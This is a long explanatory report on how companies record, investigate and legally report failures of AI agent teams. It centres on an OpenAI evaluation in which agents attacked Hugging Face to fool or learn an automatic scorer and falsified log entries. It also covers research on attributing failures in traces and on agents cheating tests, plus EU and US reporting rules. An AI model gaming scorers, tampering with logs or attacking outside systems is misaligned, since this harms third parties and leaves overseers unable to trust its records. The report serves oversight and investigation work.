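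Wijk and colleagues therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example because it had asked its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and predicted them from their neighbours. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to occur close together and the errors are larger where they are sparse. Three agents seemed to have made one discovery before the agent that announced it, but the researchers could not rule out that the estimated times were wrong. Saving the time of each action would have taken only a few characters and made these estimates unnecessary.

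Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the run. Some had gaps because an agent's virtual computer restarted and wiped the recent history, and some ended too early for reasons the researchers did not establish. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at almost the same time early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. The attack weakened afterwards. A reader who did not know that these agents had stopped together might have concluded that they had lost interest or that a defence had worked.

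Agents falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only as small tests, which is a good reason to store logs where agents can't access them. OpenAI, however, writes that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report makes this clear.

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as analysts. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the researchers sometimes noticed only much later. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an agent's deceptive request to change Hugging Face's code but did not make clear that the request was malicious. Wijk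 and colleagues think that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

The choice of analyst was also a problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models used in the attack and powered about 5% of the agents. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to protect them, but they are not confident they would have noticed. Another company could reduce this risk by having a model from a different developer read the traces, if its contracts and its customers' privacy allow.

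People made mistakes too. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE", a name that appeared all over the message board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. The agents had made up their own names on the board, so somebody had to match these to the transcripts afterwards. This would have been unnecessary if each message had carried the number of the run that produced it.

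### Two explanations of the attack

OpenAI and the outside researchers both published reports on 26 August, and the reports explain the attack somewhat differently. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to cheat by finding or stealing the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject answers they had not obtained by the intended method.

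Wijk and colleagues base their evidence on the reasoning text of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An AI analyst found that 97 of them showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or runs for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they note that the two motives are often hard to separate. OpenAI's shorter account also describes agents that already had the answer and kept going because of the scorer, which makes it closer to the researchers' view than OpenAI's technical report is.

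The difference affects the repair. If agents attack other companies to steal solutions, a developer can store the solutions more securely or remove them from the internet. Neither step would stop an agent that already has the answer and is worried about how it will be marked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Even people with the full traces did not quite agree on the cause, and a record with a single field for the cause would have hidden their disagreement.

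Readers outside OpenAI cannot settle the question, because the public reports leave out much of the evidence. As Forlini points out, OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, and its report contains no code, whereas Hugging Face's report includes code and evidence from its systems. Wijk and colleagues say only in general terms that the instructions told the agent to use one particular weakness and warned that it would fail if it used another. A company that wanted to test its own agents in a similar situation would have to guess the rest.

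### The limits OpenAI set, and what METR had asked for

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood would publish the terms of their work along with the findings. The terms were fairly restrictive. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. METR and Redwood were to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded the agents' earlier behaviour in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

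As a result, no outsider checked the events most relevant to record keeping, and OpenAI is the only source for them. The observation in late May fell outside the agreed dates. The decision on 27 June to let the run continue and the misunderstanding of 5 July fell within them, but none of the seven questions covered how OpenAI's staff handled warnings. The account is unflattering enough to be credible, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But an independent investigator would have asked to see what the team wrote in May and who received it.

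OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details about the research prototype's training, the size of the agents' budgets and how the virtual computers restarted. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark in the text.

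The researchers took no payment, but they acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. While drafting, they knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and this influenced some of their decisions about what to reword or remove. They stand by their findings. OpenAI invited them by choice, whatever the law may have required it to report. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about whether companies would extend future invitations.

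Shortly before the investigation began, METR had proposed how to conduct such work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. AI companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active and whether the agents colluded or deceived anyone. They would then trace the behaviour to its origins in training and judge whether the company's planned fixes would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

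| Access that METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved, to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the research prototype; GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
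| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Experiments that remove part of the training data to see its effect | Outside the agreed scope |

Like Macrae's advice to hospitals, the proposal calls for a simple log of many events, from which investigators choose a few to study in detail. It would suit developers better than deployers, because a company that rents a model cannot search the training data or retrain the model. The shop could still follow the first half of the proposal by asking somebody who did not build the agent team to read the trace and interview the engineers.

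### How far one case can be generalised

This case shows in detail how a company can have the evidence of a failure and still not act on it, but not how often that happens. OpenAI and the outside researchers spent weeks on these events because they were extraordinary, and nobody has examined a random sample of less dramatic failures in the same way. If responders at other companies usually pass such observations on, those incidents may stay minor and go unreported.

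The case also does not yield a rate for the agents' behaviour, because the total number of agents is reported only roughly. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation, of which about 1,200 used the board. That would be 6% of 20,000 agents but 1.5% of 80,000. Even an exact percentage would apply only to this test, because the behaviour depended heavily on the tasks and the settings.

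ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to find the board. OpenAI later ran the evaluation with the harness and system prompt from one of its commercial products, and found that this could reduce agents' attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, but they suggest that rates from the July evaluation could be far higher than those for customers' agents.

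Some evidence suggests that the behaviour itself was not unique. OpenAI's researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, and other companies' agents have reportedly done the same. METR also says that Anthropic has reported agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

A deployer can check for the breakdown that occurred at OpenAI without knowing how common these failures are. A manager could take the most recent alert about the agent team that was dismissed, give a new problem with the same software to an engineer other than the one who dismissed it, and see whether that engineer finds the earlier alert and the reason for dismissing it.

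## Experiments: finding causes in logs and learning from past failures

OpenAI and its outside investigators disagreed about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, even though both could read the agents' reasoning text. Researchers have studied the same difficulty on a smaller scale, mostly using failed runs on test tasks with known answers. Some experiments measure how well people or models can find the cause of a failure in a trace. Others measure whether records of past failures improve later work, which is much of the reason for keeping a database.

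### Types of failure

Several studies build on the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which appeared in 2025. With six expert annotators, its developers examined more than 200 tasks run on seven popular frameworks for building agent teams. They drew their categories from traces of these runs and refined them by repeatedly checking whether different annotators gave the same trace the same labels.

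The resulting list has 14 failure modes in three groups. The first group, specification issues, includes disobeying the task specification and repeating steps. The second, misalignment between agents, includes failing to ask for clarification and ignoring another agent's input. The third covers failures to check the result properly. The account deletions at the online shop would need at least two labels, one for the planner's wrong description and one for the reviewer's approval.

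The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This statistic measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance produced 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 would mean they agreed on 94% of cases. An engineer who has only the finished list would probably agree with them less often, because the annotators had practised applying the definitions while refining them.

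MAST's failure modes also reflect the teams it was built from, whose agents shared a workspace and an orchestrator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep private records and may work for different parties, as the shop's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent would. Three of MAST's modes, including loss of conversation history, do not arise in these teams. These teams also have failure modes with no counterpart in MAST, such as "undiscovered capability".

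A team can also fail without one clear mistake. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified 3,211 failed runs in which agents worked on a problem over several rounds. Trouble correcting errors and reaching a decision was more common than an isolated mistake in the first round, and many failures emerged only after the agents had seen each other's answers. If an agent has the right answer and drops it because the others disagree, a record of the first mistake will leave out how the team handled the disagreement, which is more useful to know.

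### The step that would have changed the result

To score a search for causes, researchers need a definition of the right answer. Most use the one from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Take a failed run and replace the action at step *t* with a correct one. Leave everything before it unchanged and let the later steps follow from the correction. If the run now succeeds, step *t* was a decisive error. Several steps may pass this test, so the definition picks the earliest:

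*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*ₜ) = 0 }

*Z* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, *τ* is the original run, and *τ*ₜ is the run after someone corrects step *t*. The agent acting at step *t*\* counts as the responsible agent.

Suppose an employee asks the shop's team for the total refunds paid in March. The answer should be €15,900, but the team reports €12,400.

| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting this step save the run? |
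|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Passes the request on accurately | Nothing to correct |
| 2 | Coder | Selects refunds on orders placed in March, whenever the shop paid them | Yes |
| 3 | Coder | Adds up the selected refunds correctly | Nothing to correct |
| 4 | Reviewer | Checks the addition and approves the total | Yes, if the reviewer checks the selection and sends it back |
| 5 | Planner | Reports €12,400 | Only if the planner can check the total against another source |

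Step 2 is the decisive step. A model that works backwards from the wrong total finds it first in step 5 and may attribute the failure to the planner. A model that reads forwards may pass over step 2, because the query runs without an error and returns plausible orders, and may choose the reviewer's approval in step 4 instead. A model that chooses step 3 identifies the right agent but the wrong step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore calls agent accuracy the coarser of the two measures. An engineer who knew only the agent would have two of the coder's steps to inspect here, but could have dozens in a long run.

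The earliest decisive step is also not always the best place for a repair. The shop could prevent this particular mistake by telling the coder which date to use, but having the reviewer compare every query with the employee's request would catch other mistakes too.

The formal definition can also select a harmless early mistake as the cause of failure. Zhang and colleagues adjust the actions after step *t* "to ensure correctness", while Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, let the run continue without correcting later steps. If someone corrects all the later steps too, fixing the harmless mistake will seem to save the run. The annotators avoided this by looking for the mistakes that led directly to the failure, but this required judgement beyond what the formula specifies.

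Testing the definition by experiment is harder still, because agents' runs do not repeat exactly. If the engineer corrects the query, reruns the task and gets €15,900, this proves little if the team would have chosen the right date in eight of 20 reruns anyway. The engineer has to compare success rates with and without the correction, from the same starting point. If the correction raises successes from eight in 20 to 19 in 20, step 2 clearly mattered. But the definition refers to "turning failure into success", so somebody has to decide how large a rise is enough. With 20 reruns of each kind for every step, a 50-step trace would need 2,000 reruns. The engineer would also have to restore the files, web pages and messages as they were at each step.

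Most researchers therefore rely on judgement. For Zhang and colleagues' data, experts identified the decisive steps by reading the logs, while Liao and colleagues use a model to predict the effect of a correction. AgenTracer is an exception. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), AgenTracer's developers labelled its training data by replaying runs with corrections and by inserting faults themselves.

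### Naming the agent and naming the step

Zhang and colleagues assembled 184 failed runs into a dataset called Who&When. Of these, 126 were runs of at most ten steps by teams that an algorithm had put together for particular tasks. The other 58 were runs of up to 130 steps by Magentic-One, a carefully hand-designed team of five agents. The tasks were questions from two public tests of AI assistants.

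Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They needed about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per run, because they sometimes had to visit the same websites as the agent to see whether it had missed something. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first labels and settled these by discussion. The final dataset accepts only one answer per run, so a model gets no credit for choosing a different step, even one that an expert seriously considered.

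In 2025, the best methods identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of runs and the step that caused it in 14.2%. Giving a model the whole log worked best for finding the agent, while asking about one step at a time usually worked better for finding the step. These scores are now mostly out of date. Liao and colleagues compared the early prompts with newer methods, including their own (EMFA) and CHIEF, an earlier method from 2026.

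| Method | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, Magentic-One | Right agent, generated teams | Right step, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once (2025) | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF (2026) | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA (2026) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

EMFA works back from the wrong answer to find which earlier steps supplied information for it. It then reads forwards through those steps and notes where an error enters, spreads or gets corrected. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. From these findings it picks at most four suspected causes and prompts a model to judge which repair would have made the run succeed. In the refund example, this should help it trace the error in the later steps back to step 2.

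Methods have improved a lot since 2025, but EMFA leads CHIEF by only two of the 58 Magentic-One runs and five or six of the 126 runs by generated teams. EMFA ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and did worse with all three newer open models that Liao and colleagues tried, possibly because its prompts suit GPT-4o. The four models did not include the strongest of 2026, so the table does not show what a company could achieve with one of those. On the long Magentic-One runs, though, even the best method tested picks the wrong step two times out of three.

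A rough location may be enough for an engineer who will read the trace anyway. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the right one, the whole-log method's score on Magentic-One rose to 43%. Errors may also partly cancel out across many runs. All three of the group's 2025 methods correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures, although they were often wrong about single runs. Engineers could use such labels in a database to decide which agent to examine first, if the labelling model is not biased towards one agent. Fifty-eight runs of one team are too few to rule out such a bias.

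### Planted errors and natural ones

The highest recent scores come from tests in which researchers plant the error themselves and so know where it is. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 6,257 such failures from Who&When Pro, a successor to the original dataset. Its method, also called RecordRoute, compares the words and word fragments in each step with those in the run's other steps, and learns from labelled examples which differences mark the decisive error. It found the exact step in 90.9% of runs.

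On TraceElephant, a set of 218 failures that arose naturally, the same method found the exact step in 27.1%. Planted errors may differ in wording from the surrounding text in ways that real mistakes do not, which would help a method based on words. Runs in Who&When Pro are also shorter, averaging about six steps against 27 in TraceElephant, so even a guess is right more often. RecordRoute also had far more examples to learn from in Who&When Pro. A company should expect accuracy nearer to 27% than 91% from a tool like this on its own failures, unless its runs are short and it has thousands of labelled cases.

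Duan and colleagues also found that a model identifies the type of error more accurately when it reads less text. After choosing a step, RecordRoute got the agent, step and error type all correct in 77.5% of planted failures when it read only that step, compared with 69.3% when it read the whole trace. The whole trace includes later consequences of the error, which can look like errors of a different type.

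Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, asked models to find every error in a trace and give its type, instead of naming one decisive step. Their four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces, or nearly six per trace. The error types cover reasoning, planning and coordination, and tool execution. One measure scores the types a model reports, another scores the locations, and a third, joint accuracy, requires both to match.

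The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy of 18% on research questions and 5% on software repairs, or 11% overall. Its location accuracy on the research questions was 55%, so it often found the error but misclassified it. Some traces were too long for the models to process at once. The models are now more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

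TRAIL's annotations are still useful for designing a failure record. About 42% of the errors were wrong formatting or failures to follow instructions, and many of those had little effect. Failures of outside services were rare but could be catastrophic, so a database that ranks problems by frequency alone would list them below the formatting errors.

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one newer test accepts several defensible causes for each failure instead of one correct answer, and that another includes the inputs and tool logs available at each step. These changes bring the tests closer to how engineers work. An engineer at the shop might reasonably record both the coder's query and the reviewer's approval as causes.

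### The case for reading the logs

The attribution tests rely on the assumption that a run marked as a failure really failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, show how often this assumption can be wrong. They argue that a pass or fail result leaves out too much to judge an agent by.

First, the result may not reflect the agent's ability. Agents have passed tests by finding the answers online or by reading a program's later history, which contained the repair they were supposed to write. Scoring mistakes have also lowered results, and one bug led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. Second, success on a test may not carry over to real work. In one study, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed a popular coding test. Third, a result can hide dangerous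 behaviour. A coding agent receives the same mark whether it fails because of a typing error or by deleting a whole branch of the code.

Kirgis and colleagues take their main evidence from τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent serves simulated airline customers under a written policy. They read logs from 13 models and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an answer key that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they removed the faulty tasks, the average pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent would complete correctly five times out of five, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

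These averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, which accounts for nearly all of the rise. Part of the rise may come from how the researchers searched. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed, so they could more easily have missed faulty tasks that agents usually passed. But the specific faults are convincing. In several tasks, the answer key required a cancellation that the airline's policy prohibited, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed.

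Kirgis and colleagues also looked for cases in which a customer talked an agent into breaking the policy. This happened roughly four times as often with GPT-4 Turbo as with Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though their pass^5 scores were similar, so an airline comparing only the scores would have missed the difference. The comparison rests on only 13 tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

One of the three objections the paper answers is that people should build better tests, which would make reading logs unnecessary. Kirgis and colleagues reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Their reply is persuasive for long tasks with many possible actions, though a better answer key would have removed most of the faults in τ-Bench.

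Another objection is that only outcomes matter, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. One reply is that a test is meant to predict later behaviour, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test may disappear in use. A company that records failures has a simpler reason to look beyond outcomes, because it can hardly prevent the next failure without knowing how the last one came about.

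The hardest objection to studying logs is that people cannot read millions of words, so they use models, whose judgements also need checking. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for a particular behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task, and that imperfect readings are still useful. In their own results, the researchers confirmed 25 tasks as faulty. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of those 25, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24. With either model, a person checking only the flagged tasks would have found nearly all the faulty ones, but would still have had to examine about two-thirds of all the tasks.

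Human reviewers also disagreed. A separate team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks by hand, and the two teams agreed on 41. Their kappa was about 0.64, well below the 0.88 of MAST's annotators.

The reply to this last objection works best when the reader has a precise question, such as whether the agent broke a stated rule. It works less well for causes, as the attribution scores show and the mistakes by METR's AI analysts suggest. Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which errors matter most. An engineer looking for deleted databases can easily dismiss false alarms by hand, so the risk is missing a case. If the engineer wants to claim that a behaviour causes failures, both false alarms and missed cases can distort the answer, and the claim needs an experiment.

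### Do stored failures help?

RecordRoute learns to diagnose new failures from old ones. Duan and colleagues never split runs of the same task between training and testing, so every test task was new to the method. This is similar to a company using last year's failures to explain this year's. On the natural failures in TraceElephant, RecordRoute trained on roughly 170 labelled examples each time and located 59 of 218 errors. Two other methods trained on the same examples located 41 and 24. A database of a few hundred failures can therefore help somewhat with diagnosis, but how much depends heavily on the method. RecordRoute also did better than three general models that were given no examples, but these were small models from 2024, and a current one might do better without any database.

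Preventing a repeat of a failure is a different task from finding its cause. The best-known early method is Reflexion, from 2023. After a failed attempt, a model analyses the feedback and writes a short note on what went wrong, which the agent reads before trying again. Reflexion improved results on programming problems and text-based household tasks, among others. However, the agent usually retried the same task and had some signal that it had failed, such as a program not passing its tests. A company wants a lesson from one customer's request to help with the next customer's, and it often has no such signal.

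ReasoningBank, from 2025, comes closer to this. It turns both successful and failed runs into short general lessons and gives the agent those that seem relevant to a new task. In tests on websites, agents with these lessons did better than agents without memory. Much of the gain came from successes alone, and adding lessons from failures brought a smaller further gain. The tests also included Agent Workflow Memory, an older method that extracts routines from past runs for an agent to copy. Adding failed runs made its results slightly worse, probably because a failed run can supply a bad routine, whereas a written lesson can state what to avoid.

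A shop should therefore store a sentence such as "for refunds paid in a month, select by payment date", together with the case it came from, instead of simply giving its agents the traces of old failures as examples.

A well-written lesson can still be wrong. An agent that learned from its marks on τ-Bench Airline would have concluded from several tasks that it should cancel bookings against the airline's policy. A lesson can also address the wrong step. If the shop used EMFA to choose the step for each lesson, and EMFA were as accurate as it is on the generated teams, half of the lessons would be about a step that was not decisive. A correct lesson can also go out of date. If the shop's accounts software later records the refund date in a different field, a coder who follows the advice on payment dates will use the wrong data.

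To test whether a lesson works, the shop could run its agents on copies of similar tasks with the lesson, without it, and with lessons from successes only. The last group is needed because any extra advice may help, even if it doesn't come from a failure. The shop would also need some unrelated tasks, since a warning that prevents one mistake can make an agent too cautious elsewhere.

### What the tests leave out

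When researchers use a test with known answers, they can see which runs failed. In a live organisation, somebody has to notice the failure first, and many tasks have no single correct answer to compare with. Not having the correct answer can also make the cause harder to find. One of Zhang and colleagues' methods, which repeatedly halves the log, identified the right agent in 44% of runs by the generated teams when it had the correct answer to the task and in 30% when it did not. An engineer who receives a complaint is between these two cases, knowing that the result was wrong but perhaps not what would have been right.

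The Who&When method also assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step. Deployed teams can work in parallel, and their logs may lack the timestamps needed to order the actions, as the Hugging Face transcripts did. Staff also change files and settings while agents are working, and the agents' traces will not contain conversations between employees.

Experiments with memory usually keep the websites and tools the same throughout. They can show that a lesson helps an agent with tasks soon afterwards, but they give little evidence of whether it would still help after a year of new models, prompts and policies. They also count all failed tasks equally, so a memory that prevents ten formatting errors but causes one deleted database would look like an improvement.

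Perhaps the largest gap is in identifying causes that are not steps in the run. Who&When requires every failure to have a responsible agent and a decisive step. For the 400 deleted accounts, the correct entry would be the planner and its message to the coder. The shop's decision to hide the employee's request from the reviewer came before the run and has no step number, so a method with a perfect score would not identify it.

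## Legal duties to record and report, and why firms stay silent

The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States don't require the shop to record its decision to hide employees' requests from its reviewer, or to tell other companies about it. These laws mostly cover the largest developers, a list of high-risk uses, and severe harm. Other companies will therefore hear of the decision only if the shop chooses to tell them.

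### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on logs. They apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that companies use to choose job applicants or assess people's credit, and safety components of regulated products. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must build these systems to log events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the official text of the deployer's duties.

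The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report the incident once a causal link to the AI system is established or reasonably likely, and may send an incomplete report first. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) counts a malfunction as a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred without it. A deployer that cannot reach the provider must report the incident itself. Under the draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

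Almost none of this has any effect yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and to 2 August 2028 for products. The postponed sections include the one that defines which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 applies to almost nothing until those dates.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models ("models with systemic risk" in the Act) must already document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines and extends the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches.

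In the United States, three states regulate "frontier" developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. All three laws require reports of "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically, as *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out. Only California's is in force. The Illinois deadlines in the table come from a summary that Tech Jacks Solutions wrote before the governor signed the bill.

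| Rule and start date | Whom it binds | What they must log or document | How long they must keep it | What they must report | To whom, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers | Events, through automatic logs | At least six months | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority: 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure |
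| The same | Deployers | The system's automatic logs | At least six months | Serious incidents | Provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority: immediately |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk: in force | Providers | Serious incidents and possible remedies | No period given | Serious incidents and possible remedies | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities: without undue delay |
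| EU code of practice: in force, voluntary | Providers that sign it | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Five years | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| California, SB 53: 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers | No rule on traces | No period given | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services: 15 days. A suitable authority: 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
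| New York, RAISE Act: 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | No rule on traces | No period given | Critical safety incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services: 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315: 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | No rule on traces | No period given | Critical safety incidents | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General: 72 hours; 24 if physical harm is imminent |

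Congress has not passed a law of this kind. As drafted in July, the FRONTIER Act would have displaced all three state laws on incident reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 December, one of the bill's two main sponsors was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to expand incident reporting.

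The EU's six months would be long enough for a failure like the shop's, which was discovered after four days. But a company whose agents run on somebody else's platform may control few of the logs. The Act also does not list messages between agents or reasoning text among the events a high-risk system must log, so a company could comply and still be unable to tell which agent made the mistake.

Article 73 also requires a provider investigating a serious incident to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later judgement about the cause. This rule suits agent teams well because engineers naturally react to a failure by editing the prompt, and without a copy of the old prompt nobody can repeat the run under the same conditions.

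Small companies may also have trouble proving that they comply. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that offer an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight. They would need to show who reviews the system, what makes that person step in, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

### What the shop would have to report

Suppose the shop is in the EU, its agents run on a large American developer's model, and all the postponed rules already apply. The AI Act does not list maintaining a customer database as a high-risk use, so it does not require the shop to keep the trace or report the 400 deleted accounts.

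Even if the system were classed as high-risk, the deletion would probably not be a serious incident under EU law. The only category that might fit is serious harm to property, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concludes that "property" here appears to mean physical objects. The deletion could still be an incident under the OECD's broader definition.

The model's developer would probably owe no report either. The script used access that the shop had granted, which makes it hard to call the event a cybersecurity breach, and the developer may never hear about it. The state laws have four categories of critical safety incident, and the deletion fits none of them:

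- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this causes death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

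The $1 billion limit is very high for ordinary business failures. If the same fault cost 10,000 shops €40,000 each, the total would be €400 million, still well below it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's older privacy law, does apply, because the accounts contained personal data and losing them is a data breach. The shop must document the facts, effects and remedy, and must notify the privacy authority within 72 hours of learning about the breach unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide* notes that the GDPR's duty to notify exists alongside the AI Act's. Losing an account without any orders probably poses little risk, especially if the shop has a backup, so the shop may only have to write an internal note. That note could satisfy the GDPR without mentioning what the planner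 told the coder.

If an engineer had stopped the script in time, there would have been no breach to document, even though people could have learned the same lesson about the reviewer from the near miss.

The shop's duties depend on what the team is for, so they would be different if the planner had made the same mistake in describing a group of job applicants to a team of hiring agents. From December 2027, the shop would have to keep that team's logs for six months. If the mistake led the shop to break discrimination law, it would also have to inform the provider and the authorities. A company that builds hiring agents for its own use is normally the provider as well, so it would have to meet the provider's duties too.

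### Doubts about the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face was far more serious than anything at the shop, but Arnold and Llerena argue that the three state laws may not have required OpenAI to report it. The attack injured nobody and caused limited financial loss, so only the category for deception could apply. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on a real company. But the event would also have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which is much harder to establish. They object that a developer often cannot answer such questions before investigating, and that the report is supposed to supply this information.

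OpenAI did report the attack to the EU's AI Office, although LawAI finds the duty uncertain there too. The attack damaged no physical property, but the Commission's guidelines and the code of practice both extend the definition of a serious incident to serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither document binds the courts. The research prototype that carried out most of the attack was also never on the EU market, and the Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market (Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). LawAI answers that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and went on sale on 9 July, so a report about Sol would have to include the prototype.

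According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May. Its agents had flooded RubyGems, a public store of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. LawAI thinks the unclear definition may partly explain why OpenAI did not report it. If the companies with the most resources cannot tell which events they must report, the number of reports will depend partly on how cautious their lawyers are.

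### The case for reporting beyond frontier models

Most companies that run agent teams will never train a frontier model. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that incident reporting should cover these companies too. They argue that a threshold based on the computing power used in training cannot account for agents, whose risk depends more on how independently they act, which tools they have and where a company uses them. In June 2026, for example, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated a computer worm that used freely available models to adapt its strategy as it spread between devices.

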